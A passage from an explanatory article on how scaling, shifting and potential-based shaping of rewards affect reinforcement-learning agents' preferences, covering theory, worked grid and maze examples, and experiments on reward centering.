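| 1 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the multiplier is 0.9, and we add 1 to each reward and raise the value of the ending from 0 to 10. A two-step trajectory gains 1 + 0.9 × 1 from the rewards and 0.81 × 10 from the ending, which adds up to 10. A one-step trajectory gains 1 + 0.9 × 10, which is also 10. If we add 1 to each reward but leave the ending at 0, the two-step trajectory gains 1.9 and the one-step trajectory gains 1. The shift then differs between trajectories, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply.

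More generally, adding c to every reward under a constant discount γ shifts the utility of every trajectory by the same amount only if ending has value c/(1 − γ), the discounted total from receiving c at every step forever. With that value for ending, the constant leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

If the multipliers vary between transitions, adding a constant b to the utilities adds different amounts to different rewards. With b = 10, the reward for a transition increases by 1 if its multiplier is 0.9 and by 5 if its multiplier is 0.5.

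When m = 1, b(1 − m) is zero, so in an undiscounted task, adding a constant to the utility of every trajectory changes the value of the ending but not the rewards. The theorem that makes the zero of utility arbitrary therefore does not justify adding any nonzero constant to the per-step rewards in such a task.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a discount can be replaced by a chance that the task ends after each step, which gives another way to see why discounting makes the difference. A discount of 0.9 corresponds to a 10% chance of ending, with no discounting of the steps that do happen. If ending gives a reward of 10, it adds an expected reward of 10% × 10 = 1 to each step, which is the offset in the table. With no discount, the task has no such chance of ending, so ending adds no expected reward to any step.

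### A separate zero for each state

So far we have added the same b to the utility of every trajectory, wherever it starts. An agent in a particular state, though, only ever chooses between futures that start from that state. We can give each state its own zero without affecting any of those choices. Let z(s) be the amount we add to the utility of every trajectory that starts in state s. Repeating the calculation for a transition from s to s′, with a constant discount γ, changes the reward from r to

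r + z(s) − γz(s′).

If we define Φ(s) = −z(s), the added term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) introduced in a different way. They found that, besides applying the positive linear transformation "familiar from utility theory", a designer can add a term of this form to the reward for any function Φ, called the potential, without changing the optimal policy.

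They were motivated by a practical problem with reward shaping, the common practice of adding rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise learn slowly. The added rewards can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

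In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, gives 100, with no discounting. If we add 3 for each forward move between positions, going forwards gives 2 and going back still gives −1. Each round trip then earns 1, so the agent can collect unlimited reward by moving back and forth.

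Klassen then adds the same 3 through a potential, with values of 0, 3, 6 and 9 at the four positions and 9 at the goal. A forward move still adds 3, but a backward move now subtracts 3, so the rewards for a round trip total −2, as they did originally. The return for the ride straight to the goal rises from 97 to 106, an increase of 9, which is the potential at the goal minus the potential at the start.

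The same cancellation happens in general. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀),

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁),

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next line, so the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps it is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), regardless of the states in between. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't affect where it starts, so shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, the average potential at the start. The ranking of all policies therefore stays the same, including which ones are optimal.

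*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the analogy with physics that the word "potential" suggests. The energy needed to lift a weight against gravity depends on its initial and final heights but not on the path between them. Likewise, the total of the shaping rewards depends only on where a trajectory starts and stops and, with discounting, how many steps it takes.

Without discounting, then, the shaping rewards must add up to zero around any cycle of states (lecture slides, Brown University, 2024). The reward of 3 for moving forwards violates this condition. So does any nonzero constant, since adding c to every reward adds nc around a cycle of n steps. This agrees with the result that an undiscounted task allows no per-step offset.

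Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh arrive at potentials in another way. If an agent cares only about its first and last states, as a chess player may care only about the final position, the utility of a trajectory is Φ(end) − Φ(start). An agent whose only rewards are undiscounted shaping rewards is of this kind, so a designer has to choose the potentials at terminal states carefully when an episode can end in more than one of them.

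### Is potential-based shaping the only safe addition?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If we assume nothing further about the task, any other addition to the rewards can make the agent learn a suboptimal policy for some transition probabilities and some original reward function. Such an addition can still be harmless in a particular task. If every episode lasts exactly ten steps, for example, adding 1 to each reward adds 10 to every undiscounted return, so the agent's preferences over policies stay the same.

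The converse rests on a proof by Jenner and colleagues that if an addition gives every endless trajectory from the same state the same discounted total, it must come from a potential. Any other addition therefore gives different totals to some pair of trajectories from the same state. Suppose those totals are 2 and 5, and the agent can choose between the two trajectories in a task where the original rewards give the first a return of 1 and the second a return of 0. Under the original rewards, the agent should choose the first. With the addition, the returns are 3 and 5, so it chooses the second.

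This argument needs a task in which the agent can choose which state it reaches next. Jenner and colleagues show that the converse still holds even if the designer knows that some transitions are impossible, such as walking through a wall in a grid. It is enough that, whenever two different next states are possible from the same state, two different actions could lead to them. Then at least one task consistent with the designer's knowledge lets the agent control which of the two states it reaches. Their proof assumes a discount below 1, bounded rewards and trajectories that never end.

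The 1999 guarantee that shaping with a potential preserves the optimal policies applies to a potential that stays fixed while the agent learns. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that many recent methods revise their shaping rewards during training, so the guarantee doesn't cover them directly. After 1999, researchers extended the guarantee to potentials that depend on the time step or on the action.

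Within its conditions, any potential is allowed, and a good choice can make learning much easier. Klassen notes that if Φ(s) is the highest expected return available from s, then the best achievable return from every state in the shaped task is zero. The agent no longer has to learn how valuable each state is, since the rewards already contain that information. Designers don't know these values in advance, but they can estimate them. In one of the 1999 paper's experiments, an agent crosses a grid to a goal and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential is minus the number of moves to the goal divided by 0.8, which approximates the expected total reward on the way there.

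### What a shift of the return looks like step by step

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but it can change the ranking of lotteries over trajectories. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an episode starts in state X or state Y, and that one trajectory from X has a return of 1 and another from Y has a return of 2. In a discounted task that never ends, shaping with a potential of 0 at X and 5 at Y changes these returns to 1 and −3, which reverses the order of the two trajectories. No policy can influence the coin, so every policy's expected return falls by 2.5 and the ranking of policies stays the same.

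To preserve the ranking of lotteries as well, the potential has to be equal at all possible starting states. Skalse and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient, and that no other changes are available apart from scaling. For a discount strictly between 0 and 1, the returns of all possible trajectories from the start satisfy G′ = aG + b, with a positive, if and only if

new reward = a × old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state),

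where Φ equals −b at every starting state. Rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach may also change arbitrarily, since they never enter any return.

We have already seen that such a change has the right effect on the returns. The harder part is to show that every shift of the return must take this form. Take a = 1 and suppose the new rewards add b to the return of every possible trajectory. Pick any state s that the agent can reach, and fix one path that gets there in n steps. Let g and g′ be the old and new discounted rewards along that path. If some continuation from s has an old return of x and a new return of x′, then

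g′ + γⁿx′ = g + γⁿx + b,

and so

x′ − x = (g − g′ + b)/γⁿ.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the continuation, so the change in rewards shifts the return of every future from s by the same amount, which we call −Φ(s). At the start, n, g and g′ are all zero, so −Φ equals b there. Comparing the futures before and after a single transition then gives the shaping formula.

This lemma connects utility theory to rewards. Shifting the return by b never changes the agent's preferences over policies, and the potentials describe every way to distribute this shift over the steps. Spreading it evenly requires a potential of −b in every state, which adds b(1 − γ) to each reward. But no reward follows a terminal state under either reward function, so x and x′ are both zero there and its potential must be zero. If the agent can reach a terminal state, the shift therefore cannot be spread evenly unless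 b is zero.

The simplest of the other ways to distribute the shift is to set the potential to −b at the starting state and zero everywhere else. With b = 5 and γ = 0.9, the agent gains 5 whenever it leaves the starting state and loses 4.5 whenever it comes back. If it returns and leaves again, the loss and the second gain cancel after discounting, so every trajectory that leaves the start gains 5 in total, however long it lasts.

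### A utility that bounded rewards cannot express

All these results start from rewards, or from preferences over finite trajectories that rewards can express. Rewards may not be able to express preferences over endless trajectories. Stuart Armstrong's online essay *Utility versus Reward function* compares utility functions over complete histories of the world with reward functions that may depend on everything the agent has done and observed. If the agent knows how many steps it will take, either kind of function can be converted into the other. With an unlimited number of steps, we can turn any bounded, discounted reward function into a bounded utility function, but we can't always do the reverse.

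In Armstrong's example, an agent can go left or right at each step. The utility is 1 if it goes left forever and 0 if it ever goes right. Armstrong's method constructs the rewards from the expected utility of following a fixed reference policy from each history onward. If the reference policy is to go right, that expected utility is 0 after every history, so every reward is 0 too. The agent then has no reason to go left, even though going left forever has a utility of 1.

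Armstrong claims only that this construction fails, but no construction can work if rewards are bounded and the discount is below 1. Two trajectories that start with the same long sequence of steps have almost the same discounted return. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the return from going left for ever differs by at most about 0.0005 from the return from going left 100 times and then right. This difference shrinks towards zero as the number of steps to the left before the step to the right increases. The utility function ranks all trajectories with a step to the right equally, and ranks going left for ever strictly above them. To match it, the rewards would have to give all trajectories with a step to the right the same return. Since some of those returns are arbitrarily close to the return from going left for ever, that shared return must equal it, so the rewards can't represent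 the strict preference.

Unbounded rewards avoid the problem. The agent gets a reward of 1 on the first step, and the first time it goes right, it gets a penalty worth exactly 1 after discounting. The return is then 1 if the agent goes left forever and 0 otherwise, as required. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for first going right after 100 steps to the left is about 37,600, and it grows without limit the longer the agent waits. Without discounting, a penalty of 1 would be enough at any step.

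## Rescaling and shifting rewards in a task that never ends

Multiplying every reward by a positive number a multiplies every return by a, because

aR₁ + γaR₂ + γ²aR₃ + … = a(R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …).

Each policy value therefore changes from J to aJ. If one policy's value was 2 higher than another's, it is now 2a higher, so the ranking stays the same. The argument doesn't depend on the discount factor or trajectory length, so it also covers tasks that end. The reward after an episode ends needs no adjustment, since a times zero is zero.

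As with utilities, a has to be positive. In the task with four options, a = 0 makes every return 0, so every policy is optimal. With a = −1, the returns of 4 and 6 for the two exits become −4 and −6, so quitting and wandering tie for best and exit B is worst.

Designers can use this freedom to keep returns in a convenient range. If every reward lies between 0 and some maximum M, no return can exceed M/(1 − γ). Stanford's *Problem Session #2* (2022), a set of course exercises with solutions, therefore multiplies each reward by (1 − γ)/M, which puts every policy value between 0 and 1. If M is 8 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 800, so the designer divides each reward by 800.

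### Scaling only part of the objective

The proof assumes that the factor a multiplies everything the agent maximises. Suppose exit B damages the floor, and a separate piece of code subtracts a penalty of 3 for the damage. Exit B is then worth 6 − 3 = 3, so the agent prefers exit A, which is worth 4. If the designer doubles the task rewards but leaves the penalty at 3, exit A is worth 8 and exit B is worth 12 − 3 = 9, so the agent switches to exit B. The agent prefers exit B whenever the task rewards are more than 1.5 times their original size. If the designer had doubled the penalty too, the agent would still prefer exit A.

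The same thing happens in larger tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated robots to move forward as fast as possible. When a robot was about to fall, the program put it back in a starting position, subtracted a reset cost and let the task continue. One experiment compared reset costs of 1 and 100 without changing the other rewards. Raising the cost to 100 has the same effect on the agent's preferences as keeping it at 1 and dividing all the other rewards by 100.

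A humanoid robot needed fewer resets when it was trained with the higher reset cost. With SAC, a widely used learning algorithm, resets fell from about 215 to about 2 per 10,000 steps, while the average reward per step, not counting the reset cost, barely changed (from 7.64 to 7.61). With PPO, another algorithm, resets fell from about 202 to 112, and the average reward dropped from 7.66 to 6.28.

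SAC also has a term of its own, a bonus for acting randomly that encourages exploration. In their experiments with Atari video games, Wan and colleagues fixed the coefficient of this bonus at 0.2. If we multiplied the rewards by 10 without changing the coefficient, the agent would behave as if we had cut the coefficient to 0.02, and it would explore less.

A fixed clipping threshold causes a similar problem. Suppose each exit gives its whole reward on the last step, and the program lowers any reward above 10 to 10. Rewards of 4 and 6 stay the same. Multiplying them by 3 gives 12 and 18. The program lowers both to 10, so the agent no longer prefers exit B. Programs that learn Atari games often keep only the sign of each reward. Scaling by a positive number then has no effect, but the agent can't tell a large reward from a small one.

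### Adding a constant

In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward adds the following amount to every return:

k = c + γc + γ²c + …

Everything after the first term is γ times the whole series, so k = c + γk, which gives k = c/(1 − γ). For example, adding 1 to each reward adds 10 to every return when γ is 0.9, and 100 when γ is 0.99.

Since k is the same for every trajectory, each return changes from G to G + k. This is a positive affine transformation of the return, so it preserves the agent's ranking of lotteries over trajectories as well as its ranking of policies. This result also answers Sutton and Barto's exercise about the grid world that runs forever. Only the differences between rewards matter there, not their signs, because adding a constant can make all the rewards positive or all of them negative without changing the ranking of policies.

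We can check the same result one decision at a time. Let q(s, a) be the highest expected return available to an agent that takes action a in state s. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × the highest q(s′, a′)],

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and the agent picks the best action a′ there. The blog post *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* adds c to r and k to every q. The left-hand side rises by k and the right-hand side by c + γk, which is also k, so the equation still holds. Every action in a state gains the same k, so the best action remains the best.

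### Every policy collects the same amount of the constant

Another proof uses a policy's occupancy of each state and action, which is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with each time weighted by its discount. The policy's value is the sum of each occupancy multiplied by the expected reward for that state and action.

At every step, the agent takes one action in one state. The first step adds 1 to the total occupancy, the second adds γ, the third adds γ², and so on. The total is therefore 1/(1 − γ) under every policy, and a policy can only change how it is divided among state-action pairs. If every reward rises by c, every policy's return rises by c/(1 − γ).

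Suppose an agent starts in the left of two rooms and can stay or move at each step. Staying on the left gives a reward of 1, staying on the right gives 2, and moving gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the total occupancy is 10.

| Policy | Stay left | Move right | Stay right | Move left | Value | Value after adding −3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −20 |
| Move right, then stay | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 18 | −12 |
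| Always move | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 | −30 |

Each policy's value falls by 3 × 10 = 30, so the order stays the same even though all the values are now negative. The argument works only if the total occupancy is fixed, which it would not be if the agent could end the task.

### Without discounting

If γ is 1, the returns in a never-ending task can be infinite, but we can compare policies by their average reward per step over the long run. Adding c to each reward adds c to each average, so the order of the policies again stays the same. The averages for the three policies above are 1, 2 and 0, and subtracting 3 from each reward changes them to −2, −1 and −3.

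A finite delay does not change the long-run average. An agent that stays on the left for 1,000 steps before moving right still averages 2. To distinguish such policies, researchers add up the differences between each reward and the long-run average, a total called the differential value. An agent that moves right at once falls 2 short of the average on its first step and matches it afterwards, so its total is −2. The agent that waits also falls 1 short on each of its 1,000 steps on the left, so its total is −1,002. Adding a constant to every reward leaves these totals unchanged because it shifts the average by the same amount.

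With discounting, adding c to every reward is also a case of potential-based shaping. Every state has the same potential, Φ = −c/(1 − γ), so the shaping term γΦ − Φ equals c. When γ = 1, a constant potential adds nothing to the rewards, so the undiscounted case needs the argument about averages.

### Why the constant can still slow down learning

These proofs concern the true values of policies, but an agent has to estimate those values from experience, and adding a constant can make that much harder.

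Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of each q(s, a), usually starting from zero. After each step it calculates an error,

r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and moves Q(s, a) by a fraction of that error. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes takes a random one.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and we add 8 to every reward. All the true values rise by 800, but the estimates still start at zero. The mistake in the ice cream puzzle was similar, and as in that puzzle, multiplying the rewards causes no trouble. If the estimates start at zero and the agent stores each one separately, multiplying every reward by a positive number a also multiplies every error and every estimate by a, so the action with the highest estimate stays the same.

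Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping the rewards with a potential has the same effect on Q-learning as adding that potential to the starting estimates. For a constant potential, this means that adding c to every reward is equivalent to leaving the rewards alone and starting every estimate c/(1 − γ) lower. To see why, replace each Q in the error with Q − k. The error becomes

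r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) − k) − (Q(s, a) − k),

which is the old error plus (1 − γ)k, and (1 − γ)k is c. The two agents make identical updates if they have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided that their choices depend only on differences between estimates, as they do under most common exploration rules. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the requirement of identical experiences unrealistically strict.

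The starting estimates affect what the agent tries. If they are too low, the first action the agent tries in a state soon looks better than the others, and the agent may keep repeating it. If they are too high, each action turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent moves on to actions it hasn't tried. Wiewiora cites research showing that when an agent has to find a goal, the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the estimates start too low. With high starting estimates, it grows only polynomially if the environment is deterministic.

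*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) extends the equivalence to agents that estimate values with neural networks. It reports that adding a positive constant to the reward makes these agents more conservative, while adding a negative one makes them explore more. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* tested an ideal potential, the true optimal values, in a 25-by-25 grid and found that learning speed still depended on the starting estimates.

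### Reward centering

A large constant also causes trouble later in training, because the agent has to learn the same large number separately for every state. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three states, A, B and C, visited in a loop. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other moves give 0, so the average reward is 1. With γ = 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Each value is a shared 100, which is the average reward divided by 1 − γ, plus a small positive or negative offset. If we add 10 to every reward, the shared part grows to 1,100 but A's value is still only about 2 higher than B's, so a 1% error in an estimate could hide the difference.

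Their remedy, reward centering, estimates the average reward and subtracts it from each reward before learning. The values in the example become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Adding a constant to every reward raises the average by the same amount, so the constant cancels out once the agent has learned the new average.

Naik and colleagues tested Q-learning with and without centering on a problem in which an agent manages access to a group of servers. Jobs arrive with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8. The agent receives a reward proportional to a job's priority if it accepts the job, and nothing if it turns the job away. They created five versions of the problem by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, and ran each version 50 times for 80,000 steps per run. Before comparing the results, they subtracted the added constant from the agent's rewards.

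The five versions have the same best policy, but ordinary Q-learning performed very differently on them. These differences also appeared at other step sizes (how far each update moves an estimate, as a fraction of the error), so one badly tuned setting did not cause them. With centering, Q-learning performed about equally well on all five versions.

Naik and colleagues also measured the size of the learned values in the original version by averaging the highest estimate in each state the agent visited near the end of training.

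| Discount factor | 1/(1 − γ) | Values without centering | Values with centering |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.78 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 12.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

The values without centering grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) up to γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999, that pattern would give about 2,700, so the estimates were probably still rising when training stopped.

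Three other tasks gave similar results. In PuckWorld, an agent pushes a puck to a series of goals. In Pendulum, it balances a rod upright, and in Catch it moves a crate to catch falling fruit, with a reward of 1 for each catch and −1 for each miss. The added constants ranged from −8 to 8 in PuckWorld, −12 to 12 in Pendulum and −4 to 4 in Catch. The effect was clearest in Catch, where Q-learning with a simple linear estimator did well on the original rewards without centering, even at high discount factors. After the researchers subtracted 2 from each reward, its performance varied widely with the discount factor. With centering, Q-learning did well at every discount factor they tried.

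### Estimating the average

The simplest estimate of the average reward is a running average of the rewards received. This works if the agent follows the policy whose value it is estimating, but a Q-learning agent tries to learn the best policy while sometimes taking random actions. The running average then measures the reward from the agent's actual behaviour, not from the policy it is learning about. In one of Naik and colleagues' experiments, the policy under study had an average reward of 0.25, but the agent followed a different policy, and the running average settled at around 0.5. An error of 0.25 in the average shifts every value by 0.25/(1 − γ), or 25 when γ is 0.99.

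They therefore also tested value-based centering, which adjusts the estimated average reward after each step by a small multiple of the error that Q-learning uses to update its values. If rewards are higher than the agent expects in many states, the errors are mostly positive and the estimated average rises. The agent can then learn most of the shared part as a single number instead of relearning it in each state.

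The estimate of the average reward doesn't have to be exact. Ordinary Q-learning in effect uses an estimate of zero, and it still eventually finds the true values if it stores a separate value for each state-action pair. A better estimate mainly makes learning faster.

### Results on larger tasks

Wan and colleagues repeated the test on 15 tasks with simulated robots, using four learning algorithms based on neural networks (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO). They added 100 to every reward, trained each agent for 3 million steps, and ran each experiment ten times. In 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, the agents without centering did worse than they did with the original rewards.

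The table shows, for three of the robots, the percentage change in how far the agent's average reward exceeded that of random actions. A change of −100% means the agent did no better than random, and anything lower means it did worse.

| Robot | Centering | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | No | −137% | −126% | −85% | −63% |
| Ant | Yes | −3% | +5% | −2% | +1% |
| Hopper | No | −54% | −70% | −21% | −28% |
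| Hopper | Yes | −1% | −3% | 0% | +1% |
| Humanoid | No | −106% | −132% | −114% | −46% |
| Humanoid | Yes | −3% | −8% | −3% | −2% |

The offset was extreme, because a well-trained Hopper earns about 4 per step and adding 100 raises every value by 10,000 when γ is 0.99. But smaller constants, similar in size to the rewards, had already caused clear problems in the 2024 experiments. Subtracting 100 was also harmful in most of the robot tasks. On Swimmer, the results with centering still varied a lot, probably because none of the algorithms learned to swim reliably even with the original rewards.

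Centering was less successful against high discount factors, which also enlarge the shared part of the values. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced DDPG's score on Humanoid by 75% without centering and by 3% with it. But on a task where a humanoid had to stand up and the program never reset it, SAC lost about half its score with or without centering.

Value-based centering can go wrong in a neural network. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, trace the problem to a difference between the error an agent calculates and how much its estimate then changes. If an agent stores each estimate separately, an error of 1 moves the estimate by one step size. If the estimate is instead 2w, where w is an adjustable weight, the standard update for the same error moves w by twice the step size, so the estimate moves by four times the step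 size. The estimated average reward still moves in proportion to the original error, so it no longer keeps pace with the values. Since the next error depends on that average, the mismatch can build up.

Their solution is to update the average using how much the estimates actually changed. On the Atari game Breakout, the average-reward estimate of an undiscounted method diverged with the standard update but was much more stable with the new one. On another game, Pong, discounted Q-learning with value-based centering was stable with both updates but scored higher with the new one. The evidence for instability therefore comes mainly from the undiscounted method.

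Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026), in *Relative Value Learning*, train a network that takes two states and estimates the difference between their values, without estimating the shared part. The network learns from the difference between two rewards, so any constant added to both cancels. PPO with this network in place of the usual value estimates scored higher than standard PPO on 30 of 49 Atari games.

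They didn't test shifted rewards, and a constant could still cause problems. The method decides which actions to encourage by combining the learned differences with the rewards themselves, so an added c enters that calculation. It doesn't favour any action on average, but it adds noise to the updates. Höftmann and colleagues show that one part of the variance grows with the square of the unknown offset.

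## Adding a constant when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds the same total, c/(1 − γ), to every policy's return. An agent that can shorten or prolong its episode also controls how much the constant adds. In many tasks the agent has this control. A robot's route through a maze determines how soon it gets out, and *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot, whose decisions affect how long a conversation lasts.

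### How much each policy gains

Suppose we add c to every reward in an episode of T steps. The return rises by

S = c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c.

If we multiply S by γ and subtract the result from S, everything cancels except c − γᵀc, so (1 − γ)S = c − γᵀc. The episode therefore gains

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

Without discounting it gains cT. With discounting, the gain approaches c/(1 − γ) as the episode gets longer.

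The length of an episode can depend on chance, so we average over a policy's trajectories. Let D be the average of (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). This is the policy's expected discounted duration, the expected number of steps before the end, with each step weighted by its discount. When γ is 1, it is simply the expected episode length. If we multiply every reward by a positive number a and then add c, the value of the policy changes from J to

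aJ + cD.

D is the total occupancy from the proof for continuing tasks. In that proof it was 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the term cD never affected a comparison. When the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, D can differ between policies, so cD can affect which policy is preferred.

With discounting, D depends on more than the average length. If γ is 0.9, a policy that always takes 10 steps has a D of 6.51. A policy that takes either 1 step or 19 steps, with equal probability, also averages 10 steps, but its D is 4.82 because the later steps of the long episodes are discounted more.

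Two policies are equally good after the change if aJ₁ + cD₁ = aJ₂ + cD₂. Rearranging gives the switching point:

c/a = (J₁ − J₂)/(D₂ − D₁).

The agent prefers the policy with the longer duration if c/a is above this value, and the one with the shorter duration if c/a is below it. If the two durations are equal, the constant cancels, so adding it never changes which policy the agent prefers.

Only the ratio c/a matters, because dividing every policy's value by a turns aJ + cD into J + (c/a)D without changing the policies' order. Multiplying all rewards by 10 and then adding 1 has the same effect on the agent's preferences as adding 0.1 to the original rewards. Programs often standardise rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, then a = 1/2 and c = −3/2, so c/a = −3. The division doesn't change the agent's preferences,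 but the subtraction makes the agent behave as if each step's reward were 3 lower.

Even a constant that is tiny compared with the rewards can reverse a preference between two policies. Suppose one policy earns 100 in 50 steps and another earns 99 in 1,050 steps, without discounting. The returns differ by 1 and the lengths by 1,000, so adding any constant above 0.001 to each reward makes the slower policy better. Discounting limits this effect. Every discounted duration D lies between 1 and 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 two discounted durations can't differ by more than 9, and a constant smaller than 1/9 can't reverse a difference of 1 in value.

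### The four options with a constant added

The agent with four options could quit (1 step, return 0), take exit A (2 steps, return 4), take exit B (6 steps, return 6) or wander until the limit (100 steps, return 0). There is no discounting, so after we add c to every reward, the returns are

- c for quitting
- 4 + 2c for exit A
- 6 + 6c for exit B
- 100c for wandering.

Exit A beats quitting if 4 + 2c > c, which means c > −4. Exit B beats exit A if 6 + 6c > 4 + 2c, which means c > −0.5. Wandering beats exit B if 100c > 6 + 6c, which means c > 6/94, or about 0.064.

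The other three comparisons don't change which option is best. Exit B beats quitting when c is above −1.2, and wandering beats quitting above 0 and exit A above 4/98 (about 0.041). The agent therefore quits if c is below −4, takes exit A between −4 and −0.5, takes exit B between −0.5 and 0.064, and wanders to the limit if c is higher. The table gives the returns at one or two values in each range.

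| c | Quit | Exit A | Exit B | Wander | Best option |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| −5 | −5 | −6 | −24 | −500 | Quit |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −100 | Exit A |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | Exit B |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 5 | Exit B |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10 | Wander |

We have to subtract more than 0.5 from each reward to make the agent switch from exit B to exit A, but adding 0.07 is enough to make it wander, because exits A and B differ by only 4 steps, while exit B and wandering differ by 94. With a limit of 1,000 steps, adding anything above 6/994, or about 0.006, would make the agent wander. With no limit, any positive constant would be enough.

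Adding a constant can change the ranking without changing which policy is best. At c = 0.05, exit B is still best, but wandering now ranks above exit A. Quitting and wandering were originally tied, and any nonzero constant breaks that tie. So no nonzero constant preserves the whole ranking, though any constant between −0.5 and 0.064 preserves the optimal policy.

As c rises, the best option moves from 1 step to 2, then 6, then 100. Raising c favors longer policies in every task, because an increase of h adds hD to the value of a policy with duration D. A shorter policy can therefore never overtake a longer one as c increases.

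Discounting moves two of the three switching points. With γ = 0.9 and each exit's whole reward on the last step, exit A is worth 3.6 and exit B 3.54 before a constant is added. The discounted durations of quitting, exit A, exit B and wandering are 1, 1.9, 4.69 and almost 10. The agent still quits when the constant is below −4. It takes exit A from there to about 0.02, takes exit B up to about 0.67, and wanders above that. Exit B overtakes exit A at such a small constant because their values are nearly equal. The constant that makes the agent wander is about ten times as large as without discounting, because a hundred steps now count as almost ten.

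### Mazes

In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times. The designer treats each run as an undiscounted episode and finds that the robot isn't getting better at escaping. An escape after 10 steps and an escape after 10,000 steps both have a return of 1, so the robot has no reason to hurry.

Their later exercise is about adding a constant to the rewards in a maze. For this robot, any nonzero constant changes the task, because all escapes originally had the same return and the numerator of the switching formula is therefore zero. With c added to each reward, an escape on step T has a return of 1 + cT. If c = −0.01, escaping after 10 steps gives 0.9 and escaping after 60 steps gives 0.4, so the robot should take the shortest route. If c = 0.01, the returns are 1.1 and 1.6, and the robot does best by never leaving. A small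 negative constant improves the task if the designer wanted a fast escape.

Designers often start with a reward of −1 per step instead. An escape after T steps then has a return of −T, which becomes (c − 1)T when we add c to every reward. The shortest route stays best as long as c is below 1. At c = 1 all escapes tie, and above 1 the robot should stay in the maze. For example, adding 2 turns each −1 into +1, so slower escapes have higher returns than faster ones.

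A designer can cause the same problem by adding a constant in only part of the maze. *Reward Shaping and Gradient Monte Carlo* (Andreadis, 2024), a tutorial, describes a small grid with a reward of −1 for each ordinary move and 10 for reaching the goal. The agent hasn't learned the shorter of two routes, so the designer adds 2 to the reward for entering either of two squares along it. Entering either square now gives +1, so the agent does best by moving back and forth between them forever. If the designer adds 1 instead, these moves give a reward of 0. Going straight to the goal is then optimal, but so is moving back and forth between the two squares first.

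### The 4×3 grid

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has a well-known example in which chance also matters. The numbers come from chapter 17 of the third edition (2010), *Making Complex Decisions*. The grid is four squares wide and three high, with one blocked square in the middle row. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is.

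Every other square gives the same reward R per step, with no discounting. The book's standard value of R is −0.04, so an agent that reaches the +1 exit after 10 steps gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Russell and Norvig then vary R but keep the exits at +1 and −1.

| Reward per step, R | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
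| −0.0221 to 0 | Head for +1 but take no risk of slipping into −1 |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

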